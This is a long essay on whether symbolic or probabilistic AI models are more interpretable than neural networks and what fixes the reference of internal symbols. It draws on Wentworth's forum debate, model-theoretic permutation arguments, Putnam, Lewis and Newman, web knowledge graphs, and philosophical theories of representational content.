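The sprinkler graph does much better on McDermott's test than the happiness network. Once renamed, the happiness network shows only that one unknown thing has an unknown relation to another. The renamed sprinkler graph can still be used to calculate the probability of any combination of its variables and to predict what happens when one of them is forced to a particular value, so a programmer could reasonably still admire it. But McDermott asks only whether the code does enough to deserve its name. A graph can pass that test without showing what G4 refers to, which is Wentworth's question.

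Yudkowsky adds a stricter test, which is whether a system could regain knowledge after someone deleted it. A program that only stores "seven plus six equals thirteen" cannot recover the fact until a person types it in again, while a program that can add can work it out again. According to *Truly Part of You*, this bears on reference because the experiences from which we form a belief also connect it to what we see and do. Someone who has watched a beaver chew a log will recognise the next beaver whatever it is called, but someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not.

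Neural networks have an advantage on this test. If we erased the weights of the pavement network and trained it again on the same daily record, something like *a* − *b* could reappear, because the record contains the pattern that produced it. A rule that an engineer typed into a knowledge base would be permanently lost. Relearning requires the system to receive information from the world, but it doesn't show an observer which source of that information *a* − *b* stands for.

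Names help people with more than reference. In a user study for *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024), participants found it much easier to explain how the functions in automatically written programs called one another when the functions had apt names. Those who could not explain a low-level function often could not explain the functions that depended on it either. But some participants who couldn't work out the code guessed the relationships from the names. Such guesses may often be right if the names are well chosen, but if the names describe what the programmer hoped the code would do, people would describe the intended program instead of the actual one.

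Wentworth's point that networks at least make our ignorance obvious applies to their nodes, which have no names, but people still give suggestive names to the systems and to the tests used to evaluate them. Mitchell mentions benchmarks whose names suggested that they measured "reading comprehension" and "language understanding". The tests covered only narrow versions of these skills and often allowed statistical shortcuts, but when the best systems exceeded the human scores, newspapers announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

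### Can engineers or data supply the connection?

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that engineers ground the symbols by choosing the variables and defining how the system's inputs map to them. "Season" might come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. The objection is correct for variables like these, even if they are renamed. If "sprinkler" becomes G3 and the program still sets it by reading the valve sensor, the sensor still connects the variable to the valve.

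Wentworth replied that variables in large hand-written programs often stop matching what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs can be seen this way. For instance, if the water company has shut off the mains, the valve can be open while nothing comes out of the sprinkler. He thought the problem was much worse in a system of the same size whose variables were generated by a learning procedure. The commenter answered that this conceded the case, since a human mistake seems easier to fix than a completely opaque process. Wentworth responded that one has to compare like with like. He said a logical or probabilistic model could solve any problem that a deep network solves, but only if some of its structure were learned rather than written by hand.

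After this exchange, Wentworth's claim is narrower than his title. A hand-built graph comes with definitions, and the person who built it can often say what she meant by G4, so an inspector has something to check against the world. A learned graph may have hidden variables that nobody defined, and for these the inspector has no definition to start from, just as with a network.

A variable may not meet its definition. Another commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and considered it interpretable because one can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth considered it uninterpretable because it does not reliably track trees, so anyone who reads it as representing trees will make mistakes. They were using the word in its two senses, since the detector's structure is transparent but its label is wrong. We can predict the failure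 in autumn because we know that the detector's input stands for the colour of a point in the picture, and that deciduous leaves change colour in autumn.

Another objection is that labels belong to the model because they come with the data. Removing them changes the model's meaning, since the graph then describes an unknown process instead of a known one. This is partly right. A week of observations can count against a graph in which rain makes the road wet nine times in ten, but nobody can observe whether G2 makes G4 true. On this view, step 2 of Wentworth's argument preserves the program's behaviour but loses a claim about the world.

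The claim is about rain, though, because of how someone collected the column of data, for instance with a rain gauge. If a clerk accidentally swapped the headings "rain" and "sprinkler", training would produce the same graph with the same numbers, but the labels would make it false. Data also provide labels only for the columns a system receives. The pavement network never received a column for wetness, so *a* − *b* came without a label. A program that learned a causal graph from the same columns and added a hidden variable between rain and slipperiness would have no label for that variable either.

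### What people can learn from structure alone

Symbolic models may also need far fewer parameters. A commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* imagined a problem that takes *N* unlabelled parameters with deep learning and a much smaller number, *M*, with probabilistic programming. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, deep learning is obviously less interpretable. If *M* is a trillion and *N* a quadrillion, that may still be true, but saying so gives the wrong impression because people can't understand either model. The commenter suggested that a better title would say that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

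*N* is a thousand times *M* in both cases, so what matters is whether the smaller model is small enough for a person to study, not the ratio. Another commenter doubted that *M* would usually be much smaller than *N*. He thought a probabilistic model could use far fewer parameters only if people already understood the process well enough to constrain it, as in physics experiments, or if the data were so noisy that a simple model captured all the information in them. Pearl's graph fits the first condition, since Pearl already knew which arrows to leave out.

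Wentworth accepted in the discussion that probabilistic models could be somewhat more interpretable for the same system. He was more impressed by an argument about how a system uses its graph. A program that reasons with a graph of probabilities combines them by a known procedure, called inference, while a network's weights could be carrying out almost any computation. If researchers discovered that a network was performing inference on some enormous graph, they would count this as great progress even if they couldn't read the graph. Someone who builds a system around a graph knows this from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and said that he at least partially bought it. He added that without the inference procedure, the graph has basically the same structure as a network, since both are circuits that limit which parts can affect which.

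A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, objected that Wentworth had no actual alternatives in mind. He pointed to work that approximates complicated models with decision trees, which reach their output through a series of simple questions. He also cited Deep3, a structured system that matched the best character-by-character language models of its day. Someone replied that a tree large enough to imitate the language model GPT-3 would not be very interpretable either, because a person could trace any decision back through the tree but would struggle to predict what it would do in new circumstances without running it. The researcher thought that the ability to trace a decision was already an advantage over neural networks, and that the same complaint applied to any large piece of software.

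He is right that tracing is valuable, though Rudin's dilemma still applies. If a tree only approximates a network, the trace shows how the tree reached its decision, which may not be how the network did. But another participant pointed out that he and Wentworth were talking about different things. In a tree with a box labeled "Is there a trunk?", one can follow the arrow from the answer to the output, but one still needs to know who or what makes sure that the box responds to trunks.

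A reader can even recognise structure in a model while knowing nothing about its subject. She might notice that part of the model computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and replace that part with a standard library routine. She would have understood and improved the model without knowing whether the signal recorded a violin or the height of the tide. This case counts directly against step 3, because if interpretability were only a matter of connecting internal variables to outside things, she would not have interpreted anything.

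### Would large learned programs stay readable?

The parameter example leaves open how large a useful symbolic model would have to be. A researcher in probabilistic programming, in which people or machines write models as programs with random steps, was optimistic. He distinguished "structural interpretability" from "naming interpretability" and said that existing systems mostly have the structural kind, because people design the programs' building blocks. He cited a 2015 system by Lake and colleagues that generates handwritten characters, and a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that writes programs to model time series. Users can inspect these time-series programs to judge whether a series is likely to be periodic, follow a straight trend or change abruptly. He hoped that language models could suggest better names where the existing ones were uninformative, as they had begun to do for deliberately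 obscured code.

The main sceptic did not object to a small model of handwriting, but he worried about a model of the whole world. It would have to include that tyres are usually black, that some people think it gauche to wear white after Labor Day, and that a particular inequality is worth trying in some type of mathematical problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the one for handwriting. He also asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions the physicist Ed Witten has when he thinks about mathematics, many of which may have no name in any language.

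Automatic naming is also difficult when the words exist, because more than one name can fit the same rules. A language model that reads the rules for G4 could propose either "wet" or "sleeps badly". Its proposal would be a hypothesis about what G4 refers to, and people would still have to test it.

The optimist gave three examples of large symbolic models that are useful and, he thought, far more interpretable than learned networks, though no single person could understand the whole of any of them. Unity, a game engine, models the physical world. RenderMan, from the film studio Pixar, models how light forms images, and GLEAMviz simulates how epidemics spread. They are good evidence that size alone does not make a symbolic model unreadable. But people designed and built all three, deciding what the parts would model as they went along. The optimist himself said that the hard part was getting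 program synthesis to recreate people's ability to build such models, and that this work was still in its infancy.

The optimist and the sceptic disagreed less than it seemed. The optimist preferred learned programs to learned networks. The sceptic did too, but he expected that people would be unable to understand either by the time such systems matched human intelligence. One commenter estimated that if we needed 1,000 more units of understanding to trust very large models with critical decisions, turning a network into a fully labelled and correctly grounded graph would provide between one and five of them. This is only a guess, but a graph with a billion nodes would indeed still be very hard to predict, even if every label were correct.

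### A learned theory with invented predicates

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues developed at DeepMind, is a smaller test case. It takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a short logical theory, made up of starting facts and explicit rules, that accounts for them. The theory must meet several conditions of unity that the designers adapted from Kant. One is that every property must exclude some other, as "on" excludes "off". If the readings don't follow a simple rule by themselves, the engine can add hidden objects and new properties. Symbols for properties and relations are called predicates, and the engine gives the ones it adds bare names such as p1, p2 and p3.

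Suppose that the engine receives readings from the sprinkler valve, which are on, on, off, on, on, off. "On" sometimes leads to "on" and sometimes to "off", so the last reading isn't enough to predict the next. A theory of the kind that the engine produces would give the sprinkler three hidden states:

- The sprinkler starts in p1.
- After p1 comes p2, after p2 comes p3, and after p3 comes p1 again.
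- In p1 and p2 the valve reads "on", and in p3 it reads "off".

Anyone can follow this theory and work out that the seventh reading will be "on". It also passes McDermott's test without effort, since its names were never suggestive. We know what "on" and "off" refer to because the readings come from a sensor on a valve. (A later version of the engine starts from raw images and uses a neural network to turn them into predicates, so that even this connection is learned, and a system can arrive at correct rules for concepts that mean something unintended.)

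We can infer much less about p3 from the rules. It might stand for a refilling tank, a pause set on a timer, or a gardener's break. An engineer could call it TANK-EMPTY, and the theory would predict the same readings. The rules specify only p3's role, which is to follow two periods of watering and go with a closed valve, and all three candidates fit that role.

Wentworth's argument therefore holds for grounding but not for structural transparency. Explicit rules do not fix what their symbols stand for, even when a machine has found them and they are simple enough for a child to follow. But three short rules are plainly easier to understand than the weights of a network that makes the same forecast, and the makers of a hand-built model can also say what they meant. To find out what p3 stands for, someone would have to keep the tank full by hand. If every third reading from the valve were still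 "off", p3 would not stand for an empty tank, whatever the engineer had named it.

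## Can a formal semantics fix what a symbol refers to?

Logicians have an exact account of what it means for a symbol to refer to something, and many knowledge bases use it. A *structure* has a set of objects, called its domain. It assigns one of these objects to each name, a set of objects to each predicate such as "smokes", and a set of ordered pairs to each two-place predicate such as "causes". The sentence Causes(r, w) is true in a structure if the objects assigned to r and w, in that order, form one of the pairs assigned to "Causes". A sentence that begins "for every *x*" is true if the rest of it holds for every object in the domain.

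A structure that makes all the sentences in a knowledge base true is a *model* of it. ("Model" here does not mean a trained model.) A knowledge base *entails* a sentence if the sentence is true in every one of its models. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, gives an example in which Alice smokes, Alice is a friend of Bob, and anyone with a friend who smokes also smokes. Every structure that makes these three sentences true also makes "Bob smokes" true, so they entail it.

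### Proofs and counter-models

This semantics lets a system explain a conclusion by showing a proof. If it concludes that Bob smokes, the proof applies the rule to Alice and Bob. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a system justifies not prescribing an effective drug by citing the steps behind that decision, including that the patient is allergic to that class of drugs. The semantics also provides a standard for judging the steps. An inference procedure is sound if it derives only true conclusions from true premises, and complete if it derives everything that follows from them.

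If a conclusion does not follow, the system can show a *counter-model*, a structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose we know that Bob has a friend, that Carol is not a friend of his and that nobody is their own friend. Belle points out that Alice must be a friend of Bob if Alice, Bob and Carol are the only people. If there could be others, this doesn't follow, and one counter-model contains a fourth person, Dave, who is Bob's only friend. The user can see from the counter-model that the missing information is whether there is anybody else.

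In full first-order logic, a search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't. Delgrande and colleagues say that designers therefore often restrict the language or accept a procedure that misses some conclusions.

A more basic limit is that entailment, by definition, requires a conclusion to be true in *every* model of the premises, including models in which "Alice" denotes a teapot. The proof about Bob is reliable because it works whatever the symbols refer to, so we can't use it to find out what they refer to. The computer scientist Brian Smith, whom Delgrande and colleagues quote, similarly separated what a structure means from how it works in a well-known hypothesis about intelligent machines. He expected them to contain structures that outside observers take to express knowledge, and that produce the machines' behaviour independently of the meaning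 observers give them.

### Moving every object at once

Adding more sentences to a knowledge base can't rule out the wrong referents, as a small example shows. The domain contains the rain (object 1), the sprinkler (object 2) and the wet pavement (object 3), named r, s and w. "Causes" holds of the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3). A second assignment replaces object 1 with object 2, object 2 with object 3, and object 3 with object 1 throughout.

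| Symbol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1, the rain | 2, the sprinkler |
| s | 2, the sprinkler | 3, the wet pavement |
| w | 3, the wet pavement | 1, the rain |
| Causes | (1, 3) and (2, 3) | (2, 1) and (3, 1) |

Causes(r, w) was true because (1, 3) was on the old list. It is still true because r now denotes 2, w denotes 1, and (2, 1) is on the new list. Causes(w, r) is still false because (1, 2) is not on the new list. "Something other than r causes w" was true because of the sprinkler and is now true because of the wet pavement. Every name has a new referent, but no sentence has changed its truth value. The weather is the same, but "Causes" now stands for a relation that the sprinkler and the wet pavement bear to the rain instead of for causation.

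The same thing happens with any domain and any one-to-one rearrangement π of its objects. If a name denoted the object *a*, let it denote π(*a*), and if a predicate held of the pair (*a*, *b*), let it hold of (π(*a*), π(*b*)).

1. A simple sentence such as Causes(r, w) keeps its truth value, because a pair is on the old list exactly when the rearranged pair is on the new one. A sentence such as r = s does too, because π never sends two objects to the same place.
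2. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values if their parts do.
3. "For every *x*" keeps its truth value because the rearranged objects are the whole domain again, and what follows holds of π(*a*) exactly when it used to hold of *a*.

Button (2013) calls this the Permutation Theorem in *The Limits of Realism*. The only exceptions are trivial cases, such as a language with no names whose predicates each hold of everything or of nothing. If every object has a name, *n* objects can be arranged in *n*! ways, which is 6 for the pavement and 3,628,800 for ten objects. Adding sentences doesn't help, because the proof already covers every sentence of the language. Wentworth changed the names in a graph without changing its mathematics, whereas this proof keeps the names and rearranges the objects.

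### Putnam and the appeal to causes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used results of this kind to argue about language in general. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) asks what could make one interpretation of our words the intended one. He considers two sorts of constraint: an interpretation should make the theories we accept true, and it should agree with everything we observe or measure.

Putnam then imagines an ideal scientific theory that makes no false predictions. The theory is consistent, so by a theorem of Gödel's it has a model. Putnam takes the objects in the model that correspond to observable things and replaces them with those things. The resulting interpretation agrees with all observations and makes the whole theory true, although it may assign anything to words like "electron". If nothing more is needed for an interpretation to count as intended, the ideal theory is true,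 and it makes no sense to suppose that it might be false. Putnam concludes that we should give up the kind of realism on which even an ideal theory could be false. Button stresses that Putnam thinks his opponents are committed to the absurd result that our words lack definite referents, and doesn't believe it himself.

Putnam also applies the argument to computers. Psychologists who compare the brain to a computer often suppose that the brain calculates in an inner language, "mentalese". Putnam asks how the predicates of mentalese could ever apply to things outside the brain if the brain's understanding of the language is only its program for using it. Such a program, he says, "refers only to what is inside the computer".

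An obvious reply is that causes connect words to things. On this view, r refers to rain because rain changes the memory cell that holds the program's information about r, and the sprinkler does not. Putnam had helped develop causal theories of reference, but he says that they took for granted that people could single out an object in order to name it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he later treated causality as just another relation.

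He answers that the causal reply is "just more theory". We can see what he means by adding the memory cell to the domain as object 4, named t, and adding the sentence Causes(r, t), which is true because "Causes" now also holds of (1, 4). If we rearrange objects 1 to 3 as before and leave the cell where it is, this pair becomes (2, 4). Since r now denotes 2, Causes(r, t) is still true. The new sentence therefore doesn't ensure that r refers to the rain, because the rearrangement also reinterprets "Causes".

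David Lewis replies in *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) that this gets the constraint wrong. The object an interpretation assigns to r has to actually cause what happens in the cell; it isn't enough for the interpretation to make a sentence about causes true. The rearranged interpretation fails because it assigns the sprinkler to r, and the sprinkler has no effect on that cell. Putnam's side can then ask what makes "cause" in this reply refer to causation. Lewis admits that anyone who answers will face the same question again, but he thinks this shows only that the rules of debate favour the sceptic.

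I will not settle the general dispute by decree here.

Lewis's distinction is easy to apply to a knowledge base. A rain gauge wired to the cell can help connect r to the rain, but a sentence describing the gauge can't, however accurate it is. Putnam similarly points out that sentences about what would happen in other circumstances need an interpretation like any others. Likewise, adding a report of the full-tank experiment to the Apperception Engine's theory would not settle what p3 stands for.

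Lewis accepts that descriptions can give a few new words their referents. For example, a detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes, because the words in that description already refer. The method fails only when applied to the whole vocabulary at once, because then no words refer yet. Likewise, an engineer can define a new symbol using symbols that already have referents, but can't give all the symbols referents by defining them in terms of one another.

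Instead of a causal constraint, Lewis proposes that some things and classes are naturally better candidates for reference than others. His example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Button thinks this proposal sounds strongly like "an article of faith", since it is unclear how anyone would determine which candidates are better. The causal constraint can't fix what symbols for numbers refer to, because numbers cause nothing, and it is hard to say which causal connections count. The gauge and its cable also affect the memory cell, for example, but r isn't supposed to refer to the cable.

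### Newman's objection to Russell

Lewis credits the mathematician Max Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument by half a century. Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which held that we can know the structure of the unperceived physical world but not its qualities. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) begins by defining sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other's. For example, we can represent a group of people by dots and join two dots with a line if those people know each other. The dots and lines then have the same structure as the group, though being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

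Newman objected that we learn almost nothing about a set of things from the claim that some relation with a certain structure exists among them. For example, the list (stone, teaspoon), (button, teaspoon) is a relation in the logician's sense, and it has the same structure as "Causes" had in the pavement example. Any three objects can be paired in this way. Someone who knows only that some relation on a domain has this structure therefore knows little more than how many objects the domain contains.

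Newman answers the objection that a mere list of pairs is not a real relation by arguing that real ones are easy to find. If we name the stone *a*, the button *b* and the teaspoon γ, the relation between a thing named with a Latin letter and a thing named with a Greek one holds for the same two pairs. Russell could insist on an *important* relation, but Newman sees no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect.

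Newman's remedy is to specify the relation. Russell would have to admit that we directly understand what it is for two unperceived events to be causally next to each other, and then claim that the world has a certain structure with respect to that relation. The claim would no longer be trivial, because the stone and the button don't cause the teaspoon. But Newman points out that if we can know one thing about the unperceived world besides its structure, Russell needs a reason why we can't know others.

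Fixing what the relation means also reduces the number of possible referents. If "Causes" has to stand for actual causation, only two of the six ways to assign the names in the pavement example remain. The name w must denote the wet pavement, which is the only effect, but r could denote the rain and s the sprinkler, or the reverse. We could rule out the reverse by also fixing the meaning of "happens on 30% of days", which is true of the rain but not of the sprinkler in the cloudy-weather graph. But if the domain also contains the hot bedroom, the exercise and the bad night's sleep from the previous section, the names could denote those instead, because they fit the same graph with the same numbers.

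Newman's remedy appears in recent work on language models. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) compares the vectors that language models produce for words with brain scans of people reading or hearing the same words. The researchers learned a mapping from scans to vectors and tested it on words they had not used to learn it. With one set of scans, taken while people read a Harry Potter book, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates up to about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

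Li and colleagues argue that Newman's objection doesn't apply because they specify a relation, being nearest neighbours, and it is the same relation on both sides. This does make the finding non-trivial, since most ways of arranging the words would not have matched. But they learned the mapping from scans and vectors that they had already paired by word, and they compared representations with other representations. The match therefore doesn't show by itself what either set refers to. (Whether a mapping between a network and an algorithm can be trivial in a similar way is a separate problem.)

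### Pictures need more than structure

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) gives a theory of representation that covers structure and the connection to particular things. Wittgenstein had read about a court in Paris that used toy cars and dolls to represent a road accident. On his account, such a model is a picture whose elements stand for things. The fact that the elements are arranged in a certain way represents that the things are arranged in that way. A sentence is a picture too. In "the lorry hit the pram", the order of the words represents how the lorry and the pram are related, as the positions of the toys do in court.

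Each element of a picture must therefore be correlated with a thing, and it must be possible for those things to be arranged as the elements are. Wittgenstein calls the second condition sharing a form with reality. He compares the correlations to feelers with which the picture touches reality.

Suppose the judge finds the toys on a table after everyone has gone home. She can see that one car is touching another, and she could work out where a third would fit. The arrangement matches thousands of collisions in Paris but depicts none in particular. If a clerk tells her that the red car stands for the defendant's taxi and the blue one for the baker's van, the model depicts one event.

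The courtroom model can be false only once its parts are correlated with particular things, because otherwise there is nothing in particular for it to misrepresent. Wittgenstein holds that a picture represents what it does whether it is true or false, and that one has to compare it with reality to find out which. If the taxi never touched the van, the model with its correlations is a false picture of that afternoon. But the *Tractatus* says very little about how the correlations come about. In the courtroom, someone who could already refer to the taxi set them up.

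### Names on the web

Engineers have tried to set up such correlations on a large scale with web knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples, such as one identifier for Paris, one for "is the capital of" and one for France. The identifiers look like web addresses, so that people who have never met can use the same one and be sure it is the same symbol. The designers meant the identifiers to name things outside the computer, such as cities, people and chemical elements. The standard semantics for these graphs is model-theoretic, so the permutation result applies to them too.

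Patrick Hayes and Harry Halpin's *In Defense of Ambiguity* (2008) distinguishes *access* from *reference*. A web address gives access to a page because machines deliver that page on request. No machine can deliver the Eiffel Tower, so an identifier for the tower can only refer to it. On the web, it does so through descriptions that people attach to the identifier, and these always leave some room for interpretation. Hayes and Halpin add that finer distinctions often increase the ambiguity. If engineers start to distinguish the tower from the site it stands on, they have to ask which of the two each earlier use of the identifier referred to.

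The problem becomes practical when people combine graphs. The Web Ontology Language, OWL, has a relation called owl:sameAs, which states that two identifiers name the same thing. A reasoning program may then transfer every fact about one identifier to the other. *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same* (Halpin, Hayes and colleagues, 2010) examines how people use this relation and gives sodium as an example. The database OpenCyc used its identifier for sodium whose atoms all have the same number of neutrons, while DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia, used a single identifier to cover every isotope. If owl:sameAs links the two, a program can conclude that all sodium has 12 neutrons per atom, which is false of sodium-22.

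Halpin and colleagues found several kinds of misuse of owl:sameAs links, which are meant to connect names for the same thing. Some people linked things that were merely very similar, or linked a thing to something that represents it, such as a person to a web page about her. Others linked two names for one thing although some of the facts held only in the context of one of the names. In a random sample of links that Halpin and colleagues checked, a substantial share did not connect identical things.

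Logic can expose such a mistake if the combined graph is inconsistent, for instance because it also includes a statement that some sodium has 11 neutrons per atom. If nobody has stated a conflicting fact, the combined graph is consistent, and the two identifiers name one object in all of its models. Somebody then has to know what the people who wrote each graph were describing to discover the mistake.

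### Knowledge bases with one interpretation

Some knowledge bases come close to having a single interpretation. The computer scientist Hector Levesque called them *vivid*. Such a knowledge base lists simple positive facts and adds three assumptions: different names denote different objects, no objects exist besides those with names, and any simple statement not on the list is false. Delgrande and colleagues call the last assumption the closed-world assumption and note that ordinary databases treat negation the same way.

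In the pavement example, there are three objects, so there are 27 ways to assign referents to r, s and w, and 512 possible sets of pairs for "Causes", which makes 13,824 structures. The two facts Causes(r, w) and Causes(s, w) are true in 4,608 of them. In some of these, all three names refer to the rain, and in others the pavement causes itself. Adding the assumptions leaves only six structures.

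The system can now answer every question by looking up the facts. It can explain a negative answer without searching for a counter-model, because every sentence has the same truth value in all six structures. But the answers can still be wrong if the assumptions are wrong. If a burst pipe also wets the pavement and nobody has entered that fact, the system will answer that nothing but r and s causes w.

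The six structures that remain are rearrangements of the original one. In two of them r refers to the rain, in two to the sprinkler and in two to the wet pavement. Another six structures have a stone, a button and a teaspoon as their domain. Logicians therefore say that a vivid knowledge base has one interpretation *up to isomorphism*, meaning that its models differ only in which objects occupy which places. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* describes such knowledge as far from trivial, since it is knowledge of how the relations between objects are structured, though not of which objects they are.

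## What could tie an internal state to something outside the system?

The sentences in a knowledge base don't determine which objects its names refer to. Similarly, the weights of the pavement network don't determine what *a* − *b* represents. We can call this quantity *D*, so that its name doesn't assume an answer. *D* is 1 if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and 0 otherwise. When rain falls on the tent and the pavement stays dry, *D* is still 1, which is a mistake if *D* represents wet pavement but correct if it represents rain or a running sprinkler.

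Deciding between the two requires a theory of content, an account of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) gives the example of a state that might represent cats, dogs or cat-shaped things. A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes, since a state can only be right about something if it could have been wrong. The main theories differ on *D*.

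### Causes

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Rain fills a gauge, the gauge sends a signal, and *D* becomes 1. Wet pavement is another effect of the rain and doesn't cause *D*, so *D* doesn't represent it. A running sprinkler can also set *D* to 1, so *D* represents rain or a running sprinkler, and it is correct under the tent.

An informational theory requires only that the state and the thing be correlated, so wet pavement could be what *D* refers to. But *D* correlates more closely with "rain or sprinkler" than with wet pavement, so a theory that favours the closest correlation gives the same answer as the causal theory.

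Both theories have trouble explaining how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a child empties a bucket into the gauge on a dry morning, and *D* becomes 1. That looks like a mistake. But emptying a bucket into the gauge reliably makes *D* equal 1 too, so perhaps *D* represents "rain, a running sprinkler or a bucket in the gauge" and is correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that dogs usually cause but that a horse in poor light can also cause. A theory has to explain why that state isn't a correct representation of "dog or badly lit horse". They add that the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause the state, so a theory must also specify which link in this causal chain the state represents.

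Fodor replied that mistakes depend on the correct cases and not the reverse. If the gauge stopped responding to rain, it would also stop responding to buckets, but if a fence kept children away, it would still respond to rain. This ranks rain above the bucket. However, rain affects *D* only by putting water in the gauge, so the same reasoning ranks water in the gauge above rain. If *D* refers to water in the gauge, the bucket doesn't cause a mistake.

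### Functions

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske defended in the 1980s, hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The state is mistaken if it is active when that thing is absent. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. Frogs kept this habit because most of those things were flies, which fed them. A frog that catches some other small black thing has therefore failed, even though it did what it always does.

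In the pavement network, training adjusted the weights until the forecasts of slipperiness fitted the record. *D* improved the forecasts because the pavement was slippery on many of the days when *D* was 1, and it was slippery because it was wet. Rain that never reached the pavement would not have helped *D* improve them. On this theory *D* represents wet pavement, and it is wrong under the tent. One could argue that *D* represents slippery pavement instead, since the training procedure scored forecasts of slipperiness. Pesonen complains in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* that, after decades of research, teleosemantics still has trouble with indeterminate contents, even in simple cases.

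A bigger worry is whether a network has functions at all. Classical teleosemantics derives functions from evolution, and networks didn't evolve. Donald Davidson raised a related problem by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This "Swampman" behaves exactly like the original but has no history, so on the classical theory his thoughts are about nothing. The same could happen with the pavement network, which has so few weights that someone choosing them at random could happen to pick the ones that training found. The two networks would be identical, but if functions depend on history, only the trained one would represent anything.

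Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but he thinks they acquire it once Swampman starts to learn from feedback and keeps the behaviour that succeeds. On his view, a function can come from natural selection, from a contribution to a system's own survival or from learning by feedback. Training a network is learning by feedback, so *D* has a function in the trained network, and the random copy could acquire one if somebody trained it further. This answer is reasonable, but it means that two identical files can differ in content, so an inspector can't read content off the weights alone and also needs to know how the network was made.

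Landau and Keren stress that a state's function depends on both what produces it and what uses it. Suppose that engineers connect *D* to a second program, which decides whether to water the lawn next to the pavement, and they keep that program because the lawn thrives. With the tent over the pavement, the forecast of slipperiness is wrong, but the decision about the lawn is right because rain fell there. The forecast relies on *D* correlating with water on the pavement, while the lawn decision relies on it correlating with water on the grass. An inspector who studied only what makes *D* equal 1 would miss this difference.

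### Roles and maps

Conceptual-role, or inferentialist, theories identify a state by its place in a system's reasoning, but a role among internal states does not connect any of them to the world. *D* follows from rain or the sprinkler and leads to a forecast of slipperiness, which is roughly the role wetness plays in our own thinking. A bad night's sleep has the same role in the renamed graph, where it follows from heat or exercise and leads to an unproductive day.

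Pesonen mentions another difficulty. People draw all sorts of personal conclusions from "the pavement is wet". If all of these conclusions contribute to the content, hardly any two people share a concept, and a network's concepts would change whenever retraining moved a weight slightly. If only some contribute, we need to separate the inferences that belong to the meaning from those that only reflect beliefs about the world, and philosophers have largely given up on drawing that line strictly.

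The usual remedy is a two-factor theory, in which causal contact fixes some referents and inferential role fixes others. But the two factors can conflict. The causes of *D* suggest "rain or sprinkler", while its role suggests "wet pavement", and the theory doesn't include a rule for choosing between them. If the factors always agreed, one of them would be redundant. Pesonen considers settling each case by experiment, but doubts that this would make the theory work.

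Structural theories are modelled on maps. Their best-known example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains cells that are each active mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of navigation, the rat can find the shortest route to its goal by going through this pattern while staying still.

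*D* alone is too simple to be a map, but a larger network might have one such state for each of forty paving stones, with strong connections between the states for neighbouring stones. A structural theory would use each state's place in this pattern to identify which stone it represents. But by Newman's objection to Russell, the pattern fits any forty objects under some relation, and it could fit forty panes in a greenhouse roof under the same relation, adjacency. Structural theorists reply that a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it to succeed at something. The forecasts succeed because of the paving stones, not the panes.

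### The history of a word

Externalists hold that what we refer to depends partly on facts outside our heads. In Saul Kripke's account of names, someone first names a person or thing, such as a baby, and others then learn the name from one another. A man who overhears the name "Feynman" can refer to Richard Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, because the chain of speakers leads back to Feynman.

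Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, extend this idea to machines. They compare searching a network's calculations for its content to examining a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable. A banknote has value because of how people use it, and Cappelen and Dever expect a system's content to depend on its environment and society in the same way.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that classifies a mortgage applicant called Lucie as high risk. Kripke's account does not apply to it directly, because SmartCredit never took part in a naming ceremony and has no intention to use a term as others do. Cappelen and Dever regard these features as peculiar to humans, the only examples philosophers had in mind, and look for a more general pattern. Programmers gave SmartCredit old cases labelled "high risk" or "low risk", scored its answers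 against those labels and adjusted its weights. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training anchors SmartCredit's output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony anchors a baby's name to the baby.

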